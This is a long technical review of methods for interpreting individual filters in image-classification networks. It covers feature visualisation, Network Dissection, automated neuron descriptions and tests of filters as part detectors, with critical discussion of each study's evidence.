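Using jitter and the Fourier parameterisation, Olah and colleagues made a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet. They describe the pictures as progressing from edges in the first layers through textures, patterns and parts to objects in the last. This sequence resembles the order in which Zeiler and Fergus had described their projections four years earlier, and it became a standard summary of how these networks work.

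Some of the sequence follows from the architecture. A filter that covers a square a dozen pixels wide can't respond to a whole dog, however the network is trained. The deeper layers are more informative because their filters cover enough of the image to respond to almost anything, and many of their pictures do look like parts or objects. But most of the pictures come from the whole-map objective, which can make a shape filter look like a texture filter, so the texture and pattern stages may be somewhat overstated.

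Zhu and Cangelosi report much the same progression in MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. Its first few layers produced pictures of edges and fine stripes, the middle ones honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the later ones fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. As in 2017, the researchers were interpreting pictures they had made themselves. Neither team counted how many filters in each layer fit the description, and people who look for such a sequence are likely to find examples of it. Some filters also don't fit the sequence. For example, unit 55 in mixed4e, one of GoogLeNet's later layers, responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

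### Unit 143, or how a dog's head became fur

The GoogLeNet filter that responded to a furry-looking spoon is unit 143 in mixed4a, one of the middle layers. The ordinary loop produced an image with both eyes and only downward-curving edges, which looks like the top of a dog's head. From that image alone, one would conclude that the unit responds to parts.

Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards the images for being different from one another. To compare two images, they first computed for each one a table G with an entry for every pair of filters in a layer:

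```
G_ij = sum over positions of (activation of filter i) × (activation of filter j)
```

The table records which filters fire together and how strongly, but not where they fire. Moving the same eyes to another corner leaves G almost unchanged, so there is no reward for doing it. The images therefore have to differ in texture or content, and each must still excite the unit.

Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. Olah and colleagues concluded from this, and from the spoon, that the unit responds mostly to fur texture.

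The word "mostly" matters here because the eyes are still unexplained. Olah and colleagues warn that a diversity term can make unrelated things appear, including eyes, but here the eyes were in the picture made without it. Perhaps the eyes add a little to the response, in which case "fur, and somewhat more so on a face" would be a better description. A count of the unit's responses to labelled dog faces, dog flanks and fur coats would answer this, but Olah and colleagues don't give one. The example does show that an image can maximise a filter's response and still contain things that aren't necessary for the filter to respond.

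A diversity term can also blend things that are separate in reality. A unit in mixed5a, a later layer, responded to many kinds of ball, but the images didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

Cadena and colleagues explain why several random starts can't replace a diversity term. They built a model of a cell that responds to stripes of one width and angle, wherever the dark and light bands fall. Its response never dropped below 80% of the maximum as the bands shifted, but one placement was very slightly better than the others, and four of six random starts converged on it. So the agreement between random starts that impressed Erhan and colleagues doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing.

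Their own diversity term rewards the smallest distance between any two images in the set, because rewarding the average distance can produce duplicates. With six images of stripes, the average is highest when three are identical and the other three are their exact opposites, so the set contains only two distinct images. Applied to one of VGG-19's early layers, the term made the images at least twice as different from one another, and up to 100 times for some filters, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. Filters in an untrained copy of the network allowed much less variety, so the network had learned this tolerance, which a single image cannot show.

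### Methods from 2023 to 2026

The 2017 recipe works less well on larger networks, where Fel and colleagues found that fine noise returns even when the loop adjusts waves. They proposed a stricter rule called MACO. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and lets the loop change only the phases. The picture therefore has the same amount of fine detail as an average photograph, even if the filter responds to clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need magnitudes that differ from those of natural images.

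They evaluated MACO on class outputs only, so their results don't establish that its pictures are any better for a filter in a middle layer. Six other networks assigned the intended class to between 82% and 97% of the pictures made from a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. They also showed 174 people pictures for a class output, followed by two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy would excite the output more. People who had seen MACO's pictures chose correctly more often than those who had seen the 2017 method's pictures, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no pictures.

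In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to fix two other faults, endless repetition and irrelevant content. They collect the real image patches that excite a neuron most, then adjust the synthetic image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for those patches, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. To compare two feature maps, they sort the values in each and match them in order, largest with largest and so on. If the real patches give 9, 1, 0 and 0 and the synthetic image gives 9, 9, 9 and 0, the two extra nines count as errors, and correcting them removes surplus copies of the pattern.

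If a neuron responds to beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, matching real patches also matches the grass. To avoid this, they multiply every activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target neuron. In their example from ResNet-50, channels for both ears and background were active, but only the ear channel had high relevance for an ear neuron. The weighting is meant to address the problem of the grass filter directly, but the relevance scores come from another modified backward pass through the network. Sixt and colleagues found that many such passes largely ignore the later layers, so the scores themselves need testing.

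For class outputs of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues report how often the network and CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images, each assigned a picture to the intended class.

| Pictures from | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier class-only method | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
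| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

MACO's 29% is strikingly low, given that other networks recognised its pictures more than 80% of the time in tests by Fel and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, which presumably explains much of the gap. The gap also suggests that one team's ranking of methods may not hold in another team's set-up.

VITAL's study of 58 people included neurons inside the network. Participants saw the real patches that excited a neuron most and rated how well the synthetic picture matched them. VITAL's pictures got far more high ratings than MACO's, but VITAL builds its pictures to match patches of this kind, and MACO doesn't use them. The ratings therefore show that VITAL imitates the patches well, but not that its pictures reveal more about what the neuron responds to than the patches already did.

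Zhu and Cangelosi were aiming at coverage more than quality. They use one Fourier-based procedure, with random transformations and 1,000 steps, for class outputs and middle layers of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They judged the pictures by eye, with no scores and no human study. One of their readings seems doubtful. MobileNet's class pictures showed clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, which they take as a sign that the network relies on local features. But MobileNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before scoring, so several ladybirds can score higher than one. (The other two convolutional networks average in the same way and repeated themselves less, so the objective may not be the whole explanation.)

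In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) question whether to look for a maximum at all. (This is not the Zhou who measured AlexNet's receptive fields.) They point out that maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty is a hidden assumption about which images are likely. The most probable image can also be quite untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which in practice never happens.

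They propose drawing samples from a different distribution:

```
q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(β × s(x))
```

Here p(x) is how likely an image is as a photograph, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0.5, an image with an activation of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of an equally likely image with an activation of 4. For p(x) they use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step they nudge the image to raise the activation. They use no text prompt, which they count as an advantage over methods such as *DEXTER* because many features have no name.

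They tested the method on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The targets were features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than raw filters. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models rated how clear the common theme was in sets of four pictures, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator with prompts. The activations were roughly equal, at about 15 to 17, so the new method made the pictures clearer without weakening the response.

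But the raters judged clarity, and a diffusion model makes clear pictures of almost anything. Nobody checked whether the raters' descriptions predicted how the features respond to new photographs, and the study had no comparison with real top-activating images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can favour plausible scenes over evidence that affects the network but doesn't look natural. For a wheel feature, p(x) is higher for wheels on cars, because photographs show them that way. The samples would fairly represent the photographs in which the feature is active, but they wouldn't show whether it responds to the wheel or to the car.

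## Matching filters to labelled objects, parts and materials

Once people have outlined every dog, wheel and patch of grass in a large collection of photographs, a program can compare those outlines with the places where a filter fires. This method, called Network Dissection, grew out of a study in which people named what the filters responded to.

### Naming a filter from sixty photographs

Zhou and colleagues measured the empirical receptive fields of AlexNet's filters and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name what the filters responded to. For each filter, a worker saw the active regions of the 60 images it responded to most strongly. The worker wrote down the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit and put the theme into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects,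 or scenes. As a check, workers had to reject three images with strongly negative scores before they could submit an answer.

A filter's precision is the share of images that fit its theme. About 60% of the filters in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues sorted only those into types. The network trained on Places had more filters for objects and scenes, while the network trained on ImageNet had more for simple elements, colours and, especially around conv4, object parts.

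The Places network learned filters for objects even though its labels, unlike ImageNet's, don't name objects. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that objects are the parts of a scene, and each network learned the parts of whatever it had to recognise. Some of their measurements support this. In the Places network, the number of pool5 filters for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue for telling scenes apart, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was.

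The division wasn't clean, though. The ImageNet network had 15 pool5 filters for dogs, plus several for dogs' bodies or legs. The Places network had six for lamps, but each responded to a particular type of lamp, so none was strictly an object-level feature. Of the Places network's 256 pool5 filters, 115 didn't detect objects.

### Network Dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a labelled dataset called Broden, which merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels are assigned pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

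The procedure for one filter is:

1. Run every photograph in Broden through the network and record the filter's feature map.
2. Find the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all photographs. (A later version of the method uses 1%.)
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring activations.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds the level from step 2. These pixels form the filter's region.
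5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the region and the concept's outlines:

```
        pixels in both, added up over all photographs
IoU = -------------------------------------------------
        pixels in either, added up over all photographs
```

6. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting how many different concepts its filters match. They report that changing the cutoff changes the number of matches but not the ranking of networks.

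The cutoff is this low partly because of step 3. AlexNet's fifth-layer maps are 13 activations wide, so each activation stands for a square about 17 pixels wide. The enlarged region is a rounded blob that can't follow the outline of a thin leg, so even an ideal leg filter would score well below 1.

### A dog and its head

Suppose a dog covers 10,000 pixels of a photograph, and its head takes up 2,000 of them. The filter's region covers 1,800 pixels, of which 1,750 are on the dog, including 1,600 on its head.

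| Concept | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| head | 1,600 | 1,800 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 2,200 | 0.73 |
| dog | 1,750 | 1,800 + 10,000 − 1,750 = 10,050 | 0.17 |

Both "head" and "dog" pass the cutoff, and the filter is labelled "head" because its IoU with that concept is higher. If the vocabulary had no entry for heads, the same activations would get the filter labelled a dog detector, and it would be counted as an object detector instead of a part detector in the layer's tally.

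If the collection holds ten such dogs and the filter fires on only one of them, the outlines of the other nine still count in the denominator. The IoU falls to 0.02 for "dog" and to 1,600 / 20,200 = 0.08 for "head", which is still high enough for the filter to qualify as a head detector.

A match still carries some information. If a region and a concept each cover 1% of all pixels and are unrelated, their IoU will be about 0.005, so an IoU of 0.04 is roughly eight times what chance would give. But with equal areas, a filter reaches 0.04 when only 8% of its region lies on the concept, so calling it a "detector" overstates the match.

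People still accepted most of the automatic names. Raters looked at 15 top images for each filter in an AlexNet trained on Places, with the active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the 194 of 256 fifth-layer filters that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that raters accepted 75% of the automatic names for objects, 75% for parts and 39% for textures. Some disagreements were about the kind of feature, as when the program named a filter "crosswalk" and a person named it "horizontal lines". The raters saw only top images, so their approval doesn't show how often a filter misses what it is named for, such as a head.

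### Parts and objects, layer by layer

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used the 1% threshold, and a segmentation network, which assigns labels to every pixel, drew the outlines. These are the numbers of different concepts that filters matched in two of the layers, each of which has 512 filters:

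| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (the last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of filters matching parts peaked at conv5_1, and the number matching objects peaked two layers later, in the last convolutional layer. Zeiler and Fergus had described the same order from their projections, but without counting filters. Larger receptive fields probably explain part of the shift from parts to objects, since they grow from 132 to 196 pixels between these two layers.

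The evidence for a separate stage of parts is weaker than it looks. The number of parts hardly changes, from 25 to 22, while the number of objects nearly doubles. "Part" also has an unusual meaning here, because Bau and colleagues added four artificial parts for every class of object: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around it. Their segmentation network covers 335 classes of object and 1,452 parts, so if every class got its four halves, only about 112 of the parts are ordinary ones like "head". A filter that matches the top half of a person may well respond to heads and shoulders, but the tally doesn't show whether it responds to those or to something else in that half.

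The outlines, which a segmentation network draws, also contain errors. The network's average IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A filter that fires precisely on chairs will score poorly if the network outlines the chairs badly.

### An airplane filter and a ski resort

The scene network's training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer still matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories. They classified a photograph as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the shares of airplane and other photographs classified correctly.

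The two figures fit together because they measure different things. IoU requires the filter to cover the airplane, while the ImageNet test requires only one strong activation somewhere in the picture, which a tail fin could provide. This is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes in photographs of a new kind, and weaker evidence that it responds to the whole object. (With only two airplane categories in 1,000, even a modest rate of false alarms would also mean that most of the photographs that set it off show something else.)

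To find out whether the network uses such filters, Bau and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others. The four filters whose loss hurt "ski resort" most were ones that Network Dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed filters in groups, having ranked them on training photographs and tested the result on others:

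| Filters removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of 512 filters almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected anything else. On average over all 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important filters reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Filters that were important for many scenes also tended to match their concepts better.

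The ablation result is much stronger evidence than a picture that the network uses this filter. Snow and trees would be background to a network that had to name the skier, but this network relies on them. However, the name "snow" is based on only the top 1% of the filter's activations, whereas ablation removes all of them. The network may depend partly on the weaker activations, which nobody has named.

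A further experiment shows that a filter can respond to something other than the object it is named after. Bau and colleagues turned a ski-resort photograph into an adversarial example that the network labelled "bedroom". The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree filters fell, and filters for beds, sofas and people's heads fired in places where the photograph showed none.

### Rotating the filters

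Naming individual filters only makes sense if they are the right things to name. The next layer computes weighted sums of their activations, so mixtures of filters could matter as much as single filters. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures were just as interpretable as single units.

The 2017 paper by Bau and colleagues tests this by rotation, which replaces the filters with an equal number of mixtures without losing any information. With two filters whose activations are a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

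```
p = (a + b) / √2
q = (a − b) / √2
```

If a is high on wheels and b is high on grass, p is high on both, so neither label fits it, though q is still high only on wheels. No information is lost, since (p + q) / √2 gives back a. A later layer can therefore undo the rotation, and the network classifies exactly as well as before.

When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 filters in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, the number of different concepts matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller losses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on ImageNet, and found a drop in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated one, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The match between filters and concepts therefore comes from training, but a network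 can be about as accurate with fewer matches.

This experiment also showed that top images can be a poor guide to how well a filter matches a concept. For heads, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a random mixture whose top images looked highly consistent, but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single filter. Someone looking only at the top images would have thought the two equally good, which may be why the earlier researchers had seen no difference.

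The comparison is only with random mixtures. A mixture chosen deliberately might match a concept better than any single filter does.

### How the threshold and the vocabulary change the name

Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% of positions. Some objects went undetected at strict settings, and more filters matched colours and textures as the threshold loosened. One filter matched paintings at 0.5% and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" at looser settings.

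Arithmetic explains part of this. If a filter's region covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 20%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, even if the whole region lies on the concept. The standard threshold therefore practically rules out any concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels in the collection, and it favours parts and small objects over broad surfaces. With a region of 4%, the limit for the same concept rises to 0.2. The filter's own behaviour explains the rest. The horse filter's strongest activations fall on horses and its weaker ones on brown things in general, so both names are correct, but for different ranges of activation.

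The names given to filters also change during training. Two filters in Zhou, Bau and colleagues' network first matched "road" and later "car" and "airplane", so by this measure they changed from background features to object features. When they retrained an ImageNet network on Places, a filter for white dogs became a filter for waterfalls, after matching "white" and "crystalline" in between. Of the 117 filters that changed names in this experiment, 109 had a new concept that shared something with the old one, most often shape or texture. This suggests that the "white dog" filter had been responding partly to a white, streaky texture that happened to belong to dogs in ImageNet.

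Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a feature that no list of labels includes. They add that a filter for the legs of wooden stools would get a low score for "chair" and might not count as a detector of anything.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user type in any list of concepts. A segmentation model outlines these concepts, and a search finds the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, with the highest IoU. They also divide each filter's activations into five ranges and explain each range separately.

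Their results show how much a filter's description depends on the list of concepts. In a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, the same activations of one filter matched species and colours of birds when the list held whole-bird concepts, and parts of birds when it held parts. With a fixed list of everyday objects, filters in this network tended to be labelled "bird" or "animal", which is accurate but not useful. When La Rosa and Gilpin used photographs of ordinary scenes instead of birds, one of the best matches in a network trained only on birds was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33. A concept can therefore score highly even if it plays no part in the network's task.

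They also compared the segmentation model's outlines with human ones on a scene network. For the highest range of activations, the explanations from the two sets of outlines shared only 56% of their concepts. The mismatches were often near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". Even with three concepts combined, the average IoU in that range was 0.08. About 21% of the filters' active area lay on the named concepts, and it covered about 14% of those concepts' area.

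### Descriptions written and tested by other models

Newer methods have a language or vision-language model write the description, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. But most of them still start from a filter's top-activating images, as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out. It adds contrasting examples and reports more faithful labels as a result. Judging whether a label is faithful is a harder problem, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many of the usual scores can't be used to do so.

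One example is a filter that responds to pets. Across six photographs, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of a filter's firings that fit a description, and recall is the share of photographs fitting the description that make the filter fire. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms.) If a filter fires for all pets and nothing else, "pet" and "animal" have the same precision, because precision is calculated only from photographs that make the filter fire, while "pet" and "cat" have the same recall.

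They turned this into two tests for 18 scores. The first removes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the second adds as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A sound score should fall both times. IoU, correlation and three other scores passed. Precision on the most activating images, which is what raters measure when they approve a name from the top 15, never fell when wrong labels were added. Correlation was best at picking out the right description for units whose function the researchers knew, such as class outputs. The IoU result supports Network Dissection's choice of score, though not its cutoff of 0.04.

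Many recent methods check a description by generating images from it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, study the second-to-last layer of several networks. In a ResNet, each neuron there is the average of one feature map. They discard neurons with no clear preference. For each remaining neuron, they group the images that activate it most and match each group to phrases from a list. Then they generate pictures from each phrase and count how many activate the neuron above its top-1% level. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" did so, compared with only 26% for "small round beards", although both phrases had been matched to its top images.

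On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' descriptions averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. However, they calculated this figure after dropping the descriptions that scored below the initial average. That initial average was 73%, so almost half of the advantage comes from dropping the low-scoring descriptions. The measure is also a form of recall, so a filter that responds to all dogs would get full marks for "poodle". Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as a limit of generated images in general, because such images can show whether a description is sufficient to excite a filter but not what else excites it.

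Testing on photographs from the web has the same weakness if researchers look only at how often a neuron responds to the concept it is labelled with. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new pictures of the concept activate the neuron, and 32 of its 64 neurons passed. The "field" neuron passed even though it also responded to most other pictures.

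*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeats the cycle of guessing and testing. A language model is given the best descriptions so far with their scores and proposes a new one. A generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the description's score. After ten rounds, a quarter of the winning descriptions on average were not in the starting vocabulary of 1,000 ImageNet categories. One neuron started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". The new description scores higher, but the score, like Google's dumbbell pictures, doesn't show whether the neuron's activation depends on the weights, the arms or both.

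Zaigrajew and colleagues added a check on real photographs because their main scores fail some of the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. A separate vision-language model rated how well each photograph fitted a neuron's description, and they correlated the ratings with the neuron's activations. Their method had the highest average correlation, at about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. They take this as a sign that the descriptions fit the neuron's whole range of activations. It is hard to draw that conclusion from a correlation so close to zero, though inaccurate ratings may partly explain the low value.

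They also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the matching neuron's activation dropped almost to zero. Because the surroundings stay in the picture, this test comes closer than any overlap score to separating a neuron's response to an object from its response to the surroundings. But the editor sometimes left the object in or added artefacts, so a surprising activation could mean either a wrong description or a bad edit.

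## Testing filters as detectors of object parts

Network Dissection labels a filter a head detector even if its overlap with heads is barely above 4%. In 2016, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested filters on the much harder task of finding parts reliably. They scored AlexNet's filters as detectors of wheels, heads, tails and other parts, using the same method computer-vision researchers use for purpose-built detectors. They wanted to measure whether filters in the deeper layers generally respond to parts, an impression that Zeiler and Fergus's projections had helped create.

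The test was deliberately easy for the filters. The copy of AlexNet had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to recognise the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, the collection to which PASCAL-Part adds part outlines. Each test image showed one object, cropped with a narrow margin and stretched to the network's input size, so there was little background to cause false alarms. The network had also been trained on these images, though without part labels.

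### From a peak to a box

For one filter and one kind of part, the test goes as follows:

1. Run every crop through the network and find all the local peaks in the filter's feature map. Each peak counts as a detection, however weak, and its activation is the detection's score.
2. Draw a box on the crop that covers the peak's receptive field.
3. Move and resize the box with a regressor, a formula fitted to the labelled parts.
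4. Where several boxes nearly coincide, keep only the one with the highest score.
5. Count a box as correct if its IoU with a box around a labelled part is at least 0.4, and as a false alarm otherwise.
6. Rank the detections by score and compute the average precision.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall in one number. Suppose the crops contain four wheels, and a filter's ranked detections are a wheel, a door, another wheel and then only doors. Precision is 1/1 when the filter finds the first wheel and 2/3 when it finds the second. The two wheels it misses count as zero, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 42%.

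The regressor matters a great deal. Without it, a part inside the receptive field would have to cover about a fifth of the whole crop to pass. A receptive field in AlexNet's fifth layer is 163 pixels wide and covers 26,569 pixels. A wheel with a 60-by-60-pixel box covers only 3,600 of them, so the IoU is 0.14 even if the receptive field is perfectly centred on the wheel.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for every pair of filter and part. Each regressor predicts the part's position, width and height from weighted sums of the two coordinates of the receptive field's centre and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 square around the peak. Their reasoning was that a filter that always fires at the bottom edge of a wheel is a good wheel detector, even though its receptive field is the wrong size and centred on the wrong spot.

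### How much of the score the regressor supplies

The best fifth-layer filter for each of the 105 parts had an AP of 6.1% on average with receptive fields alone and 19.0% with the regressor. Without the regressor, the filters could detect only large parts, such as the torsos of birds and cows.

The first layer shows how far this help goes. Its filters cover 11 × 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours, yet with a regressor the best of them scored 73.0% on the bodies of bottles. These are the average precisions, in percent, of the best single filter in the first and last convolutional layers:

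| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 |
| bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 |

An edge filter is not a torso detector, even if it scores above zero as one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regressor enlarges the tiny receptive fields to the right size, and that without it the first layer scores zero on large parts such as torsos. But the regressor is also given the position of the filter's peak response in the crop, and every crop contains one object of a known class that fills the frame. A box of typical size in the typical place will overlap most horses' torsos, whatever the filter responds to. So for large parts, a high AP in layer 5 is weak evidence of what the filter detects,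 and the gain over layer 1 is more informative. By that measure, the filters for people's heads and bicycle wheels are convincing, but the one for bottle bodies is not.

### Combining filters

One filter may respond only to large wheels seen from the side and another only to small ones seen at an angle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore looked for the set of filters whose pooled detections had the highest AP. A layer of 256 filters has too many subsets to test each one, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It began with 200 random sets of about five filters each. In each of 100 rounds, it favoured the sets with the highest AP, mixed their members and made a few random changes.

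In layer 5, combining filters chosen by the search raised the average AP from 19.0% to 24.2%. Pooling the individually best filters, in sets of the same size, gave no improvement (18.8%), because these filters tend to find the same instances of a part, such as the same wheels, and add to each other's false alarms. Of the filters the search chose, 57% were not among the individually best. Pooling all 256 filters gave 9.2%.

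The result seems stable, since ten searches for car wheels each yielded about 16 filters and almost identical AP, around 39%. A person's head was an exception among parts, because no combination of filters detected it better than the single best filter.

### Thirty-four parts out of 105

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as "emerging" in the network if the best combination in layer 5 had an AP above 30%. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. They rightly call this threshold generous, because a detector reaches 30% if it finds 60% of the parts and half of its detections are wrong throughout the ranking.

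If false alarms don't count, 71 parts had some combination of filters that found more than half of their labelled examples. For car doors, bicycle wheels and dogs' heads, combinations found as many as 80%. The difference between 71 and 34 comes from combinations that fire on the part but also on a lot of other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the filters are weak part detectors.

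Large parts did best, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object. The regressor's advantage on large parts must explain some of this, but it can't easily explain why the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people had APs of around 60% when they take up only about 20% of the object. Aeroplane engines (7.0%), horses' ears (6.6%) and people's feet (2.6%) were among the failures.

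A low AP doesn't always count against the filters, because detecting parts is hard even for networks built to do it. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, trained a purpose-built detector on PASCAL-Part. Its average AP was 5 points higher when it used the object's class and appearance and the part's usual position as well as the part's own appearance. A filter has no training on part labels. But the filters in the 2016 test had a regressor with access to position, and the researchers fitted the regressors, chose the combinations and computed the scores on the same images. On new images, fewer than 34 parts would probably score above 30%.

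### Deeper layers and differently trained networks

The average AP of the best combinations rose through AlexNet's five convolutional layers, from 9.6% in the first to 14.4%, 19.1%, 21.1% and 24.2% in the others. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then repeated the test on networks that had been trained differently or had a different architecture. In VGG-16, they tested the last layer of the third, fourth and fifth blocks.

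| Network and training | Layer or block 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet then PASCAL objects | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, Places scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, PASCAL objects only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then PASCAL objects | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

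The scene-trained network stands out because its score hardly rises with depth. Zhou and colleagues had found that a Places network has fewer part filters and more object filters than an ImageNet one, and the detection scores are consistent with that finding. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a network learns parts to the extent that its task needs them. Unfamiliarity with the PASCAL images can't fully explain the Places network's result, because the network trained only on ImageNet never trained on those images either, and it scored 23.2%.

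The larger VGG-16 improves little on AlexNet. It scores about two points higher after training on PASCAL and one point lower without that training. Its last convolutional layer also has 512 filters instead of 256, so the search has more filters to choose from. If depth alone turned filters into part detectors, VGG-16, with 13 convolutional layers, should have done much better than AlexNet, with five.

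### Ten photographs of each class

PASCAL-Part has no outlines for many parts, such as door handles, so a filter that fails the detection test might still respond to something with a name. To find out, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked an expert annotator about every pairing of the 256 fifth-layer filters with the 16 object classes, 4,096 in all. If at least seven of the filter's ten top images for that class had something in common, the annotator named it and marked it as a part, background or something else.

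On average over the classes, the answers were:

| What the filter responded to | Share of the 256 filters |
| --- | --- |
| a semantic part of the object | 7% |
| background, such as grass, road or sky | 3% |
| another concept, such as a colour, a texture or a piece of a part | 10% |
| nothing the annotator could identify | 78% |

The 7% is the share of AlexNet's filters that detect parts of one class at a time, about 18 filters for cars, 18 for cats and so on, though people often quote it as the share that detect parts of any class. A filter that fires only on bicycle spokes would get a "no" for each of the other 15 classes. For cats, for example, the annotators would see its ten strongest responses to cats, all of them weak. The share of filters that match a part of at least one class must therefore be at least 7% and could be far higher.

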